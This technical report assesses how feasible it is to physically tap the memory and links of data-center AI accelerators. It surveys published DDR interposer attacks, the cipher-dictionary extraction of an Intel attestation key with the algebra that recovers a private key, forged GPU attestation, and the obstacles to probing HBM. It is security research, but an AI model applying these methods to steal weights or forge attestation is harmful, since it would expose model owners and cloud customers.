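# How feasible it is to probe the memory and links of data-center AI accelerators

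## What a physical tap must do, and where data travels in an AI server

A data-center AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). To run a model, it needs the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers produced by training. The weights reach it over wires. Physical probing means attaching equipment to those wires to read or alter the signals on them. An attacker might want the weights, users' prompts and answers, the secret keys that protect both, or only the design of the neural network.

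Some connections are much harder to tap than others. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) recorded traffic between a server's main processor (CPU) and its memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. The accelerator's own memory sits inside a sealed package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of NVIDIA's security hardware, judges that probing this memory would be technically hard, with a high risk of ruining the chip.

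### The path of the weights

The DGX B300, a current NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, contains most of the relevant wires. A model's weights typically start on storage machines elsewhere in the building and travel to the server over a network. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists glass-fibre cables with plug-in transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, and a separate storage network that uses InfiniBand, a standard common in supercomputers. Storage traffic enters the server through a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The card passes the data over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices, to one of two Intel Xeon CPUs. The CPU writes the weights into system memory, which is on removable modules called DIMMs and totals 2 TB by default, according to NVIDIA. Eight solid-state drives can hold a local copy.

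The weights go from system memory to the GPUs over PCIe. The HGX B300, the board that carries the eight GPUs, has eight PCIe links of sixteen lanes each, according to NVIDIA's specification. Each GPU package, the sealed unit soldered to the board, holds the processor die and 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a language model's weights stay in HBM for as long as the model is serving users, and that the GPU reads them again for every token (word or piece of a word) it produces. A tap on PCIe therefore has to be recording when the model loads, whereas the wires to HBM carry the weights for as long as the model is producing tokens.

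GPUs working on the same model also exchange data, mostly intermediate results rather than weights. Within the server they use NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, which runs through two switch chips. Data bound for other servers go from each GPU over PCIe to a ConnectX-8 network card in the same tray, then leave by cable at up to 800 gigabits a second.

Newer machines spread the same path over a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to Kyle Aubrey, NVIDIA's director of technical marketing, the CPUs use low-power LPDDR5X memory on small removable modules and connect to the GPUs through a chip-to-chip version of NVLink. The NVLink connections between GPUs leave each tray through connectors at a cabled "spine" and end in separate switch trays.

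| Stretch | Link | Where the wire lies |
|---|---|---|
| Storage to server | InfiniBand or Ethernet | Fibre cable |
| Network card to CPU | PCIe | Circuit board |
| CPU to system memory | DDR5, or LPDDR5X in Vera Rubin | Circuit board, through a module's connector |
| CPU to GPU | PCIe; also NVLink-C2C in Vera Rubin | Circuit boards and the connectors between them |
| GPU to its own memory | HBM | Inside the package |
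| GPU to GPU | NVLink | Circuit board in an eight-GPU server; connectors and cables in a rack |
| GPU to other servers | PCIe, then InfiniBand or Ethernet | Circuit board, then cable |

### Five requirements

A tap on any of these links must do five things, and failing at any one of them makes the rest useless.

1. Reach the wire. A DIMM lifts out of its socket, so a small board fits between the two. HBM is the opposite case: Patel and colleagues count over 1,000 wires between one HBM3E stack and its processor, packed too densely for any circuit board, and all of them lie under the dies inside the package.

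2. Leave the signal working. Extra metal on a fast wire weakens and reflects the signal, and if the receiver starts misreading bits, the machine crashes or drops the link. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, dealt with this by using a repeater chip, which copied the memory commands to their instrument. Attackers can also slow the memory down. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that WireTap, an attack on server memory, captured traffic at 1,333 million transfers a second, half the speed of a common DDR4-2666 module.

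3. Sample fast enough. A logic analyser, an instrument that records many digital signals at once, must take at least one sample per clock cycle to catch every memory command. DDR4 memory runs at 800 to 1,600 million cycles a second. The data wires are harder to follow than the command wires because they carry two values per cycle.

4. Cover enough wires, and store what they carry. Lee and colleagues work this out for one DDR4-2400 module. Its 32 address wires produce 4.47 GiB of recordings a second, and its 64 data wires 17.88 GiB. An analyser with 64 GiB of memory can therefore log addresses for about 14 seconds. NVIDIA gives the bandwidth between a Rubin GPU and its HBM as 19.2 TB/s, a thousand times the data rate of that DDR4 module. At full speed the same 64 GiB would be full in less than four milliseconds.

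5. Decode the recording. A memory chip receives no tidy request for "byte 5,000 of the model". It receives a command that opens a row in one of its banks, and later a command to read a column, and the analyst has to reconstruct each location from the two. The location then needs translating into an address that means something to the software, by a rule that differs between processors and that Intel does not publish. Lee and colleagues had to work it out for their particular CPU. Caches make the record patchy as well, since data that the processor already holds on its own die never cross the memory wires at all.

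The word "interposer" has two unrelated meanings. In research on attacks, a probing interposer is a small board that goes between a memory module and its socket. Chip designers use the word for a thin layer under the processor and the HBM whose fine wires connect them. This layer is usually made of silicon, and is then called a silicon interposer. When Patel and colleagues write that HBM requires an interposer, they mean this layer, which is an ordinary part of the product.

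### Contents, addresses and timing

The most valuable thing a tap can capture is readable contents, such as weights, prompts or keys. Encryption is meant to prevent that, but it usually leaves other information exposed. On a memory bus, addresses travel on separate wires, and Lee and colleagues point out that the CPU has to send them unencrypted because standard memory cannot decrypt them. They recovered most of a confidential document, without breaking the encryption, by tracking which memory locations a spell-checker looked up while running in encrypted memory. Each dictionary word has its own location, so the sequence of lookups revealed words in the document. Recording only the addresses also takes a quarter of the storage that recording the data would.

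Where even the addresses are hidden, an eavesdropper still learns when data moved and how much.

This can be enough to expose a neural network's design. A network computes its layers in a fixed order, and each layer reads its weights and the previous layer's output before writing its own output. Changes in the pattern of reads and writes therefore mark the boundaries between layers, and the length and rhythm of the reads give the layers' dimensions. Time and data volume give the same information more coarsely, because a wider layer moves more data and a deeper network takes longer to finish.

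Researchers have tested this mainly on image-recognition networks. *SparseLock* (2023) describes finding layer dimensions by applying a Fourier transform, which detects periodic signals, to the memory accesses. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) reconstructed layers, connections and sizes on an off-the-shelf NVIDIA GPU from address traces and PCIe events. Inputs crafted to fool the network succeeded 75.9% of the time when the attacker knew its structure, compared with at most 25.5% otherwise. Timing alone reveals less. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (2018) inferred the network's depth from its total running time, but had to search for the rest.

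Knowing a model's structure is still far from having its weights. *NeuroPlug* (2024) compares four well-known attacks and reports that only one, by Hua and colleagues, recovered parameters as well as architecture. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes that attack as working even when the memory is fully encrypted, but the attack targeted convolutional networks on custom accelerators. It is weak evidence that the same could be done to a language model with hundreds of billions of weights spread over many GPUs.

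### Channels and interleaving

Requirement four is harder to meet than the figures for a single module suggest, because a server spreads its data across several sets of wires. It divides memory into channels, each with its own command, address and data wires. It then interleaves the data, placing neighbouring addresses on different channels so that all the channels can work at once. NVIDIA advises builders of B300 servers to fill every channel evenly for this reason.

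Suppose a machine has 16 memory channels and assigns memory to them in 256-byte pieces, one piece to each channel in turn. (Real processors use more complicated rules.) One row of a weight matrix, with 4,096 weights of two bytes each, takes up 8,192 bytes, or 32 pieces. A tap on one channel records two of those pieces, which hold 256 weights in two separate runs of 128, and misses the other 3,840 weights. For a 16 GB model, the tap records 1 GB of evenly spaced fragments, which will not run as a model.

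Sixteen memory channels is a realistic number for a server. Chuang and colleagues note that Intel requires at least eight DDR5 modules, which make 16 channels, to enable a server's memory protection. Their equipment could observe only one channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted there. This works well for a secret key, which is a few dozen bytes long. The method does not extend easily to model weights, because the tapped channel would need enough room for the whole model, and using one channel would cut the available memory bandwidth to a sixteenth.

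### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing refers to hardware modes that shield a workload from the machine's own operator. On CPUs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP run a customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts the virtual machine's private memory with a key used for it alone. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation. A GPU can only compute on readable data, so the weights end up unencrypted in its memory, and encryption protects them on the way there. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues confirmed this for several kinds of traffic but had to infer it for the weights, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed.

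Which links are encrypted depends on the hardware generation. Gu and colleagues report that NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs is left unencrypted for speed. VentureBeat writes that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink fabric.

Chip makers differ in whether they promise protection against physical probing. AMD places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP and plans no mitigation, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its security notice about the work of Chuang and colleagues. Intel (2025) also considers such attacks out of scope. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an adversary who listens on PCIe but excludes one who opens the package to probe HBM.

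A customer who sends weights to a distant server needs evidence that these protections are switched on, which attestation provides. Each NVIDIA GPU has a secret key, fixed in the silicon at manufacture, and uses it to derive another key for signing attestation reports. A report contains up to 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings. Before releasing anything secret, the customer's software should check that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, and that the fingerprints match published reference values.

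### Two ways to encrypt

How much a tap on an encrypted link reveals depends heavily on the kind of encryption. Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, which means, as Keysight explains, that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, the scrambled form that appears on the wires. If a memory location only ever holds "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper sees just two ciphertexts there and needs to learn only once which is which. An attacker can build a dictionary by writing known values to memory and recording the ciphertext each one produces.

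The alternative is to mix a fresh value into the encryption of every message, so that repeated messages look unrelated once encrypted. NVIDIA's GPUs do this for transfers over PCIe, using a counter that advances after each encryption. Gu and colleagues note that the counter also prevents replay, because an old message fails its authenticity check when resent.

Memory is a harder case because the processor must be able to read any block at any moment, so it has to keep a counter and a check value for each one. Intel's earlier SGX design did this, and Lee and colleagues found that the largest protected area on any CPU of the time was 93.5 MB. Server chips now protect up to a terabyte at hundreds of gigabytes a second, but their designers gave up the fresh values to reach that size and speed.

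A dictionary works only where the attacker can list the possible contents in advance. Intel's notice uses the term "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. A dictionary is poorly suited to weights because the cipher encrypts 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights, and there are far too many combinations to list. Signing keys are more exposed because the calculations that use them fetch entries from small tables. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key this way. An attacker with such a key can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and a customer who trusts the attestation may then send it the weights.

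## Tapping memory that sits on a circuit board

The wires between a CPU and its DDR memory are the easiest in an AI server to tap. A DDR module plugs into a socket whose dimensions follow a public standard, so a probing interposer built for one server will fit many others. The contacts along the module's edge are 0.85 mm apart, which is wide enough to solder by hand. Test-equipment companies also sell or rent probing interposers and analysers to server designers, who need to watch memory traffic when something goes wrong.

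Model weights pass through this memory when the server loads a model, and may stay there if the operator keeps a spare copy. Prompts, answers and the keys that protect a virtual machine's traffic with its GPUs also pass through it. The attacks published so far have mostly targeted keys.

### How much extra metal a fast wire tolerates

Any probe adds capacitance to the wire it touches, so more charge must flow onto the wire to change its voltage. That charge flows through the wire's resistance, so the voltage rises as V(t) = V₀(1 − e^(−t/RC)), where V₀ is the final voltage, R is the resistance and C is the added capacitance. Engineers measure rise time from 10% to 90% of the final voltage. The voltage reaches 10% at 0.105RC and 90% at 2.303RC, which gives the usual estimate for rise time, t ≈ 2.2RC.

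A probe in the middle of a memory wire with an impedance of 50 ohms is connected to wire on both sides, which act as two 50-ohm resistances in parallel, or 25 ohms. If the probe and its solder pads add one picofarad, a plausible figure for a simple design, the rise time is 2.2 × 25 × 10⁻¹² seconds, or 55 picoseconds (ps). This matters more the shorter each bit lasts.

| Memory | Rate per data wire | Time per symbol | 55 ps as a share of it |
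|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, slowed as in WireTap | 1.33 Gb/s | 750 ps | 7% |
| DDR4-2666 | 2.67 Gb/s | 375 ps | 15% |
| DDR5-4800 | 4.8 Gb/s | 208 ps | 26% |
| DDR5-6400 | 6.4 Gb/s | 156 ps | 35% |
| LPDDR5X | 8.5 Gb/s | 117 ps | 47% |
| GDDR6 | 18 Gb/s | 56 ps | 99% |
| GDDR7 | 28 Gb/s | 54 ps | 103% |

(GDDR7 uses three voltage levels instead of two and packs three bits into two symbols, so its symbols last longer than its bit rate suggests. The levels are also closer together, which leaves less room for noise.)

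On DDR4, the slower voltage rise caused by the probe takes up a small part of each bit. On DDR5 it uses up much of the margin, and on GDDR the voltage would still be rising when the next symbol began. Commercial probes reduce this problem by placing a small resistor right at the wire, which isolates most of the probe's capacitance but leaves the instrument with a weaker signal to amplify. If the wire is exposed to only 0.2 picofarads, the rise time falls to 11 ps, about a fifth of a GDDR7 symbol. The estimate therefore rules out only a crude GDDR tap. It is optimistic, though, because it leaves out reflections from the probe's own length of wire and the extra distance that an interposer adds to the path.

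### Five attacks on server memory

Researchers have built at least five taps for server memory since 2020, and the price has dropped by a factor of about a thousand.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the tap did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | DDR4 | $170,000 to buy an analyser; from $6,500 a month to rent one | Recorded addresses |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Recorded encrypted data |
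| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirected addresses |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Recorded encrypted data on one channel |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discarded writes |

**Membuster**, an attack by Lee and colleagues, followed a spell-checker's lookups. The analyser with 64 GiB of memory cost $170,000. Two slower or smaller instruments rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and these prices are probably more relevant to somebody who needs a single recording. Longer recordings were also possible. One analyser could stream a compressed log to 16 TB of solid-state storage for more than an hour at 4.8 GiB a second, slightly faster than a DDR4-2400 module's address wires produce data.

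Software was the harder part. The cache hid many of the useful accesses, and the attacker could not simply turn it off under SGX, Intel's older protection for parts of a program called enclaves. Lee and colleagues instead shrank the share of the cache available to the targeted pages and kept those pages from being swapped out of protected memory. Both steps required administrator rights on the server and a modified SGX driver. The attacker also had to know the victim program well enough to predict which secrets produce which pattern of accesses. The tap located each access to within 64 bytes, whereas an operating system that spies through page faults learns only which 4,096-byte page was accessed. It caused none of the interruptions that enclave software can watch for, and one run of the victim program was enough to leak most of the sensitive data.

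**WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted the encrypted contents of memory. The team built a passive interposer, which recorded signals without altering them, from second-hand electronics and slowed the memory bus enough for an old logic analyser to capture the traffic. According to SecurityWeek, they then took control of the SGX enclave by flushing the cache, which forces data out onto the wires. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the machine's attestation key takes 45 minutes or less.

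**Battering RAM**, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs even less, under 50 euros by KU Leuven's account, because it records nothing. Its interposer changes addresses on their way to the memory module so that several addresses lead to one physical location, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). An attacker can then reach a victim's encrypted data through an address they legitimately control, and can copy the data or put back an old version. On Intel's server version of SGX, all enclaves share one memory key, so the processor will decrypt the victim's data for the attacker. The interposer stays inactive while the machine starts up, so it passes the startup checks for duplicated addresses.

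Most of the cost of a passive tap comes from sampling fast enough and storing the results. An active tap like Battering RAM does neither, because the victim's own processor reads the memory, so a few switches can replace a logic analyser.

**TEE.fail** extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and used outdated logic analysers not designed for the job. They used this setup on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. As with WireTap, the bus had to run slowly.

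Again, much of the work was in software. The team first had to reverse-engineer how the Xeon assigns addresses to modules so that they could steer data onto the one channel they could see. They then flushed the cache to push the data onto the wires, and halted and released the protected program step by step, in time with the analyser, so that the recording began at the right moment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of the finished procedure as a three-minute attack, which presumably leaves out the months of preparation.

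Chuang and colleagues used a dictionary of ciphertexts to extract Intel's key. To sign something with an elliptic-curve key, software picks a random number k and multiplies a fixed point on the curve by it. A table of multiples makes this faster when the software works through k in small pieces. If it splits a 256-bit k into four-bit pieces, for example, it prepares a table of 16 multiples and looks up one for each of the 64 pieces. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table's entries and matched each lookup against it, so every match revealed one piece of k.

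Once k is known, simple algebra gives the private key. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where s = (z + rd)/k, z is a fingerprint of the signed message, and d is the private key. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime.) Rearranging gives d = (sk − z)/r, so one recorded signature was enough. The machine had Intel's latest updates, and its attestation status was fully trusted.

AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that prevents the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, from reading even the encrypted form of a protected machine's memory. AMD introduced it to counter earlier attacks that ran purely in software. It does not stop someone from reading the ciphertext off the wires, which is how Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine.

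### DDRop

DDRop, an active attack on DDR5 disclosed in September 2026, avoids two of TEE.fail's weaknesses because it runs at the memory's normal speed and doesn't need a bulky laboratory instrument. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) reports that someone can install the attack's circuit board in minutes and do everything afterwards in software. Parts cost $159 per system when ordering enough for ten, excluding assembly and development. Later attackers can skip much of the development because the researchers have published the board designs and firmware.

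The address trick in Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, which has a redesigned command format. DDRop exploits error handling instead. When a memory module detects a transmission error in a command, it ignores the command and alerts the processor. DDRop introduces an error into a write command and suppresses the alert, so the old data stays in memory while the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. Intel's and AMD's server encryption does not track which version of the data is the latest, so the old data still decrypts correctly.

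On Intel TDX, DDRop took over protected memory by dropping writes. Each protected virtual machine has page tables, which translate the addresses its software uses into physical locations in memory. Trusted Intel firmware manages these tables and writes empty entries to each new one before use. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker arranged to leave there. The attacker's own virtual machine can then map its memory onto any physical address in the server.

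De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways. In the first, they attacked somebody else's virtual machine. Its memory is encrypted with a different key, so anything they wrote there turned into random noise. But TDX stores a bit that records whether a machine is in debug mode, and noise turns that bit on half the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 97%. Once the bit was set, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in readable form through an official debugging interface. The attackers then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with its attestation intact.

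In the second attack, the researchers used their own virtual machine. TDX records a fingerprint of the software a virtual machine starts with, and the researchers overwrote it with the fingerprint of a legitimate program. A virtual machine with a backdoor then passed attestation as if it had started with that program.

TDX has a default mode, called logical integrity, and a stronger optional mode, called cryptographic integrity. The debug attack works only in the default mode, because the stronger one detects data written under the wrong key. Forging the fingerprint works in both modes. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the attestation was forged on Intel, not AMD.

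Spreading a model across memory channels protects its weights less against DDRop than against a passive tap. A passive tap on one of 16 channels gets only a sixteenth of the model, in fragments. With DDRop, the interposer only has to drop a few particular writes, and the processor then gives the attacker access to the victim's memory on every channel. One small board could thus expose any weights in a protected virtual machine's system memory. It would not directly expose the copy in the GPU's own memory, and the published demonstrations concern CPUs.

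All of this requires an attacker who already controls the start-up firmware and either the operating system or the hypervisor. Cloud operators have that control by default. The requirement is a serious obstacle for a technician who can open the machine but has no passwords.

### How an unprotected machine passed NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues also ran GPU workloads with no protection while showing customers a valid NVIDIA attestation, without breaking into a GPU.

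A customer who rents a protected GPU relies on two signed reports. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine, and the GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings. The software inside the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and passes it on, and it has to establish that both reports come from the same computer. The customer trusts this software because the CPU's report covers it.

An attacker with a stolen Intel key can sign a CPU report for any software, running on any machine. Chuang and colleagues could therefore present untrustworthy software as trustworthy and have it forward an NVIDIA report from a different computer. The NVIDIA report's signature was valid because the GPU in that computer was genuine and correctly configured, but the customer's work ran elsewhere, without protection. The researchers demonstrated this against dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running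 software in TDX, using two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that serves as a front end to a language model.

For a company that rents GPUs from an operator it does not fully trust, this attack is a more practical threat than a tap on the GPU's own wires. The operator receives the weights in readable form and does not have to reassemble them from fragments. The physical attack can also happen outside the data center, since someone could buy a suitable Xeon server, extract its key at home over as many attempts as it takes, and use the key elsewhere. But the attack works only if the customer is willing to send the adversary the weights. It does not help an intruder in a building where the model's owner runs its own servers and releases the weights only to machines it already knows.

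### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the TEE.fail results, but both still consider such attacks out of scope. Intel confirmed that the method applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6.

A software update would not help much. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs through microcode, the low-level code it can revise after sale. *TEE Anchor* traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption and concludes that a fix requires a hardware change.

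Vendors and researchers disagree about who should guard the machine. The vendors assume that the data center's operator keeps strangers away from the server, and *TEE Anchor* agrees that a tightly guarded building makes an interposer attack harder. Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use confidential computing because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The vendors' position is consistent and openly stated, but it means that a valid attestation from one of these CPUs gives weak assurance against an operator who is willing to open the case, unless the customer has independent reason to believe that the machine is in a safe place.

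### Soldered memory: GDDR and LPDDR

Many accelerators don't use HBM. NVIDIA's L4 and L40S, designed for running models rather than training them, use GDDR6 chips soldered around the processor, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has 96 GB of the newer GDDR7. These cards would appeal to an attacker because the weights stay in the memory and cross its wires continually while the model runs, as with HBM, but the wires are on a circuit board, outside the processor's package.

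At two bytes per weight, the 96 GB on such a card can hold at most 48 billion weights, and fewer when the running model needs space for its intermediate results. An operator can fit a larger model by compressing the weights or splitting the model over several cards, but the largest commercial models generally run on HBM machines.

Interposers exist for probing individual memory chips. Keysight's *W4640A and W4630A Series DDR4 BGA Interposers for Logic Analyzers* describes a thin, partly flexible board that sits between a soldered DDR4 chip and the circuit board and carries the signals along two "wings" to a logic analyser. The setup captures commands and data at more than 3.2 Gb/s per wire. If neighbouring components are too close, a riser lifts the assembly above them. Test-equipment makers offer similar parts for LPDDR and GDDR, but many of these are for oscilloscopes, which show a few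 wires in great detail and do not log an entire bus.

Fitting an interposer to soldered memory is a much bigger job than plugging in a module. The memory chip is attached by a grid of solder balls on its underside, 78 of them for Keysight's DDR4 part and well over a hundred for a GDDR chip. A technician has to heat the chip until the solder melts, lift it off, clean the pads, then solder the interposer to the board and the chip to the interposer. Afterwards, the joints are visible only with X-rays. One bad joint can stop the whole card from working, and heating the board may damage nearby components. The card's heat sink also presses directly on the memory chips, so it no longer fits once the interposer raises them. Repair shops routinely replace memory chips on graphics cards, so a skilled person can do the soldering. But these repairs don't show that the memory would still run at 28 Gb/s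 with a tap left in place. That speed is almost nine times what Keysight quotes for its DDR4 interposer.

An attacker would also have to tap every memory chip to get all the weights. A 96 GB card made with 3 GB chips has 32 of them, on both sides of the board, and the processor spreads data evenly across them, so one tapped chip would yield only about 3% of the weights. Keysight's interposer takes two probe cables per chip, so tapping all 32 at once would require 64 cables, not counting any needed for the extra wires on a GDDR chip. An attacker could in principle tap one chip at a time and reload the same model after each round, if the data landed in the same places every time, but that would require 32 successful rounds of soldering on one card.

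A partial tap might recover prompts more easily than weights. A language model starts by looking up each token's row in a large table, the embedding table, which resembles the spell-checker's dictionary that Membuster exploited. A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers fills 8,192 bytes, enough that many of the chips hold a piece of every row. Someone watching the addresses on one or two chips could perhaps tell which row the model had fetched, and so which token the user had typed. Encrypting the data would not prevent this. The attack remains a conjecture, since nobody seems to have demonstrated it on a GPU. The processor's cache would also hide lookups of common words.

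It is unclear whether current GDDR7 server cards encrypt their memory. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, but on its HBM accelerators confidential computing has left data in the GPU's memory unencrypted, on the grounds that the package protects the wires. That reasoning does not apply to GDDR7 chips, which are soldered to the board a few centimetres from the GPU. NVIDIA may have added memory encryption for this reason, or it may treat probing of GDDR as out of scope, as Intel and AMD do for DDR5. Without encryption, an attacker could read fragments of a model's weights from each tapped chip. Even deterministic encryption would leave the attacker with ciphertext that a dictionary attack can do little with. Until NVIDIA states that a given card encrypts its GDDR7, a cautious customer should assume that it does not.

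NVIDIA's own CPUs use LPDDR as system memory. The older one, Grace, has LPDDR5X soldered close to the processor, so a tap would need the same kind of rework as on a GDDR card, though the data rate is less than a third as high. Vera's memory is on removable modules, which are easier to service and, in principle, again make it possible to insert a board between the module and the motherboard. However, the modules are small and press flat against a dense field of contacts, and at 8.5 Gb/s the one-picofarad probe from the earlier calculation would take up almost half of each bit's duration. DDRop would not transfer directly either, since it relies on the error handling of DDR5 modules. None of the five attacks targeted LPDDR. The encryption that NVIDIA promises for Vera Rubin's buses would need separate examination, especially of whether it is deterministic.

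### Where the traces in model-recovery papers came from

The best-known papers on recovering neural networks from memory traffic appear to use traces obtained in easier ways than tapping an accelerator, although this research can give the impression that such tapping is common.

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, studied what an attacker could learn by seeing which addresses an accelerator reads and writes. They assumed the attacker had this access, and because they had designed the accelerator themselves, they could log every read and write without attaching a probe. Their recovery of weights also relied on the accelerator skipping zeros when it wrote a layer's output to memory. The number of writes therefore revealed how many values were zero, and they could work back to the weights by feeding in chosen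 inputs. A GPU that writes out all its results, including zeros, does not leak in this way.

Hu and colleagues used a commercial NVIDIA GPU in their work on "architectural hints", which first appeared in 2019. A 2020 version is known as *DeepSniffer*. Their method takes as input the running time of each GPU operation and the amount of data it reads and writes. They say an attacker could get these measurements by snooping on a bus, but their own appear to have come from profiling tools, which read counters inside the chip. Such tools have to run on the machine with the right permissions.

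A profiler's data are far cleaner than a physical tap's because they cover all memory channels together and mark where each operation starts and ends. A tap records one channel or chip at a time, mixed with the traffic of everything else on the GPU, and the attacker has to work out where operations begin and end. These papers are therefore good evidence of how useful a complete trace would be, but they do little to show that anyone can get one. Lee and colleagues did capture a trace from physical wires, but from a CPU running a spell-checker and a database cache. There seems to be no published case of someone tapping a data-center GPU's memory and recovering a neural network from the recording.

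Still, a partial tap would probably reveal more about a network's structure than about its weights. Suppose a layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte weights, which takes up 32 MiB, and the hardware spreads it evenly over 16 channels. A tap on one channel captures 2 MiB of reads. The attacker does not know the missing values but can multiply by 16 to get the size of the matrix, and can do the same for every layer. An attacker who wants only the network's design could therefore manage with one tapped channel, provided the tap works at full speed and the GPU is not running several models at once.

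## Why memory inside the package is harder to tap

The published taps on server memory all fit between a memory module and its socket, but HBM has no socket. Its stacks share a package with the processor, and the wires connecting the two are a few millimetres long, with silicon above and the rest of the package below. NVIDIA relies on the package to protect these wires and doesn't encrypt the model weights that travel over them.

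### The layers of the package

The bottom layer of an accelerator's package is the substrate, a small circuit board with many layers of copper wiring. Solder balls on its underside connect it to the larger board beneath and carry power, PCIe and NVLink.

The interposer layer sits on top of the substrate. In some accelerators it is one large sheet of silicon. The B300 uses a type called CoWoS-L, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*. In this type, small silicon bridges sit inside an organic layer, under the gaps between neighbouring chips.

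The processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on this layer, and microbumps connect them to it. Patel and colleagues explain that HBM has to be right next to the processor and can use only two of the processor's four edges, because the other two serve links that leave the package. Memory makers therefore stack the dies vertically. Each stack starts with a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the processor and the memory dies above. TechInsights took apart a Micron stack from a B300 and found 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each on the base die. That makes 36 GB per stack, and eight stacks give the GPU its 288 GB. Thin vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the memory dies to the base die. All 13 dies fit into a height of about 0.72 mm.

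A metal lid or frame stiffens the package, and a heat sink or liquid-cooled plate presses on top of it. The GPU gives off more than a kilowatt of heat, so an attacker can't simply remove the cooler and observe the chips while they run. Memory is especially sensitive to heat. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the most common cause of GPU failures even in normal operation.

When the processor reads a weight from HBM, the data travels down a through-silicon via to the base die and through a microbump into the silicon interposer or bridge. The data then travels sideways for a few millimetres and up through another microbump into the processor. The data wires never continue down into the substrate, so someone who probed every solder ball under the package would find the power supply, PCIe and NVLink, but none of the HBM data wires.

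HBM has a separate test port, called direct access, which uses 176 of the microbumps on an HBM2 stack. A package designer can route this port to the outside of the package to help diagnose faulty memory, but it does not carry a copy of the normal traffic between the processor and the memory.

### Wire speed is not the obstacle

| Memory | Contact spacing | Typical wire length | Data wires | Speed per wire | Total bandwidth |
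|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5-6400 module | 0.85 mm | 5–15 cm | 64 | 6.4 Gb/s | 51 GB/s |
| GDDR7 chip | About 0.7 mm | A few cm | 32 | 28 Gb/s | 112 GB/s |
| HBM3E stack | About 0.055 mm | A few mm | 1,024 | 7.8 Gb/s | 1,000 GB/s |
| HBM4 stack | About 0.055 mm or less | A few mm | 2,048 | 7.6 Gb/s | 1,940 GB/s |

The HBM rows use two AMD accelerators as examples. The MI355X gets 8 TB/s from eight HBM3E stacks, and the MI455X gets 23.3 TB/s from twelve HBM4 stacks, according to XPU.pub (2026) and ServeTheHome. Dividing each total by the number of wires gives the speed per wire. NVIDIA's Rubin runs its HBM4 wires faster, at 9.4 Gb/s based on NVIDIA's total of 19.2 TB/s, or 10.7 Gb/s based on XPU.pub's 22 TB/s. The contact spacing is for HBM2, and later generations have spacing of the same order of magnitude.

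A GDDR7 wire carries more than three times as many bits per second as an HBM3E wire, so an instrument fast enough to capture GDDR7 signals would be more than fast enough for HBM. Patel and colleagues call HBM's signalling speeds "mediocre", and its bandwidth comes from having many wires.

The number of connections is a large part of the problem for an attacker. In *Verification of HBM through Direct Probing on MicroBumps*, Loranger and Moon describe an HBM2 stack with 3,990 microbumps in an area of 6.0 by 2.8 mm, or about 234 per square millimetre. The solder balls under a DDR4 chip are 0.8 mm apart, so about 150 microbumps would fit in the space allotted to each ball.

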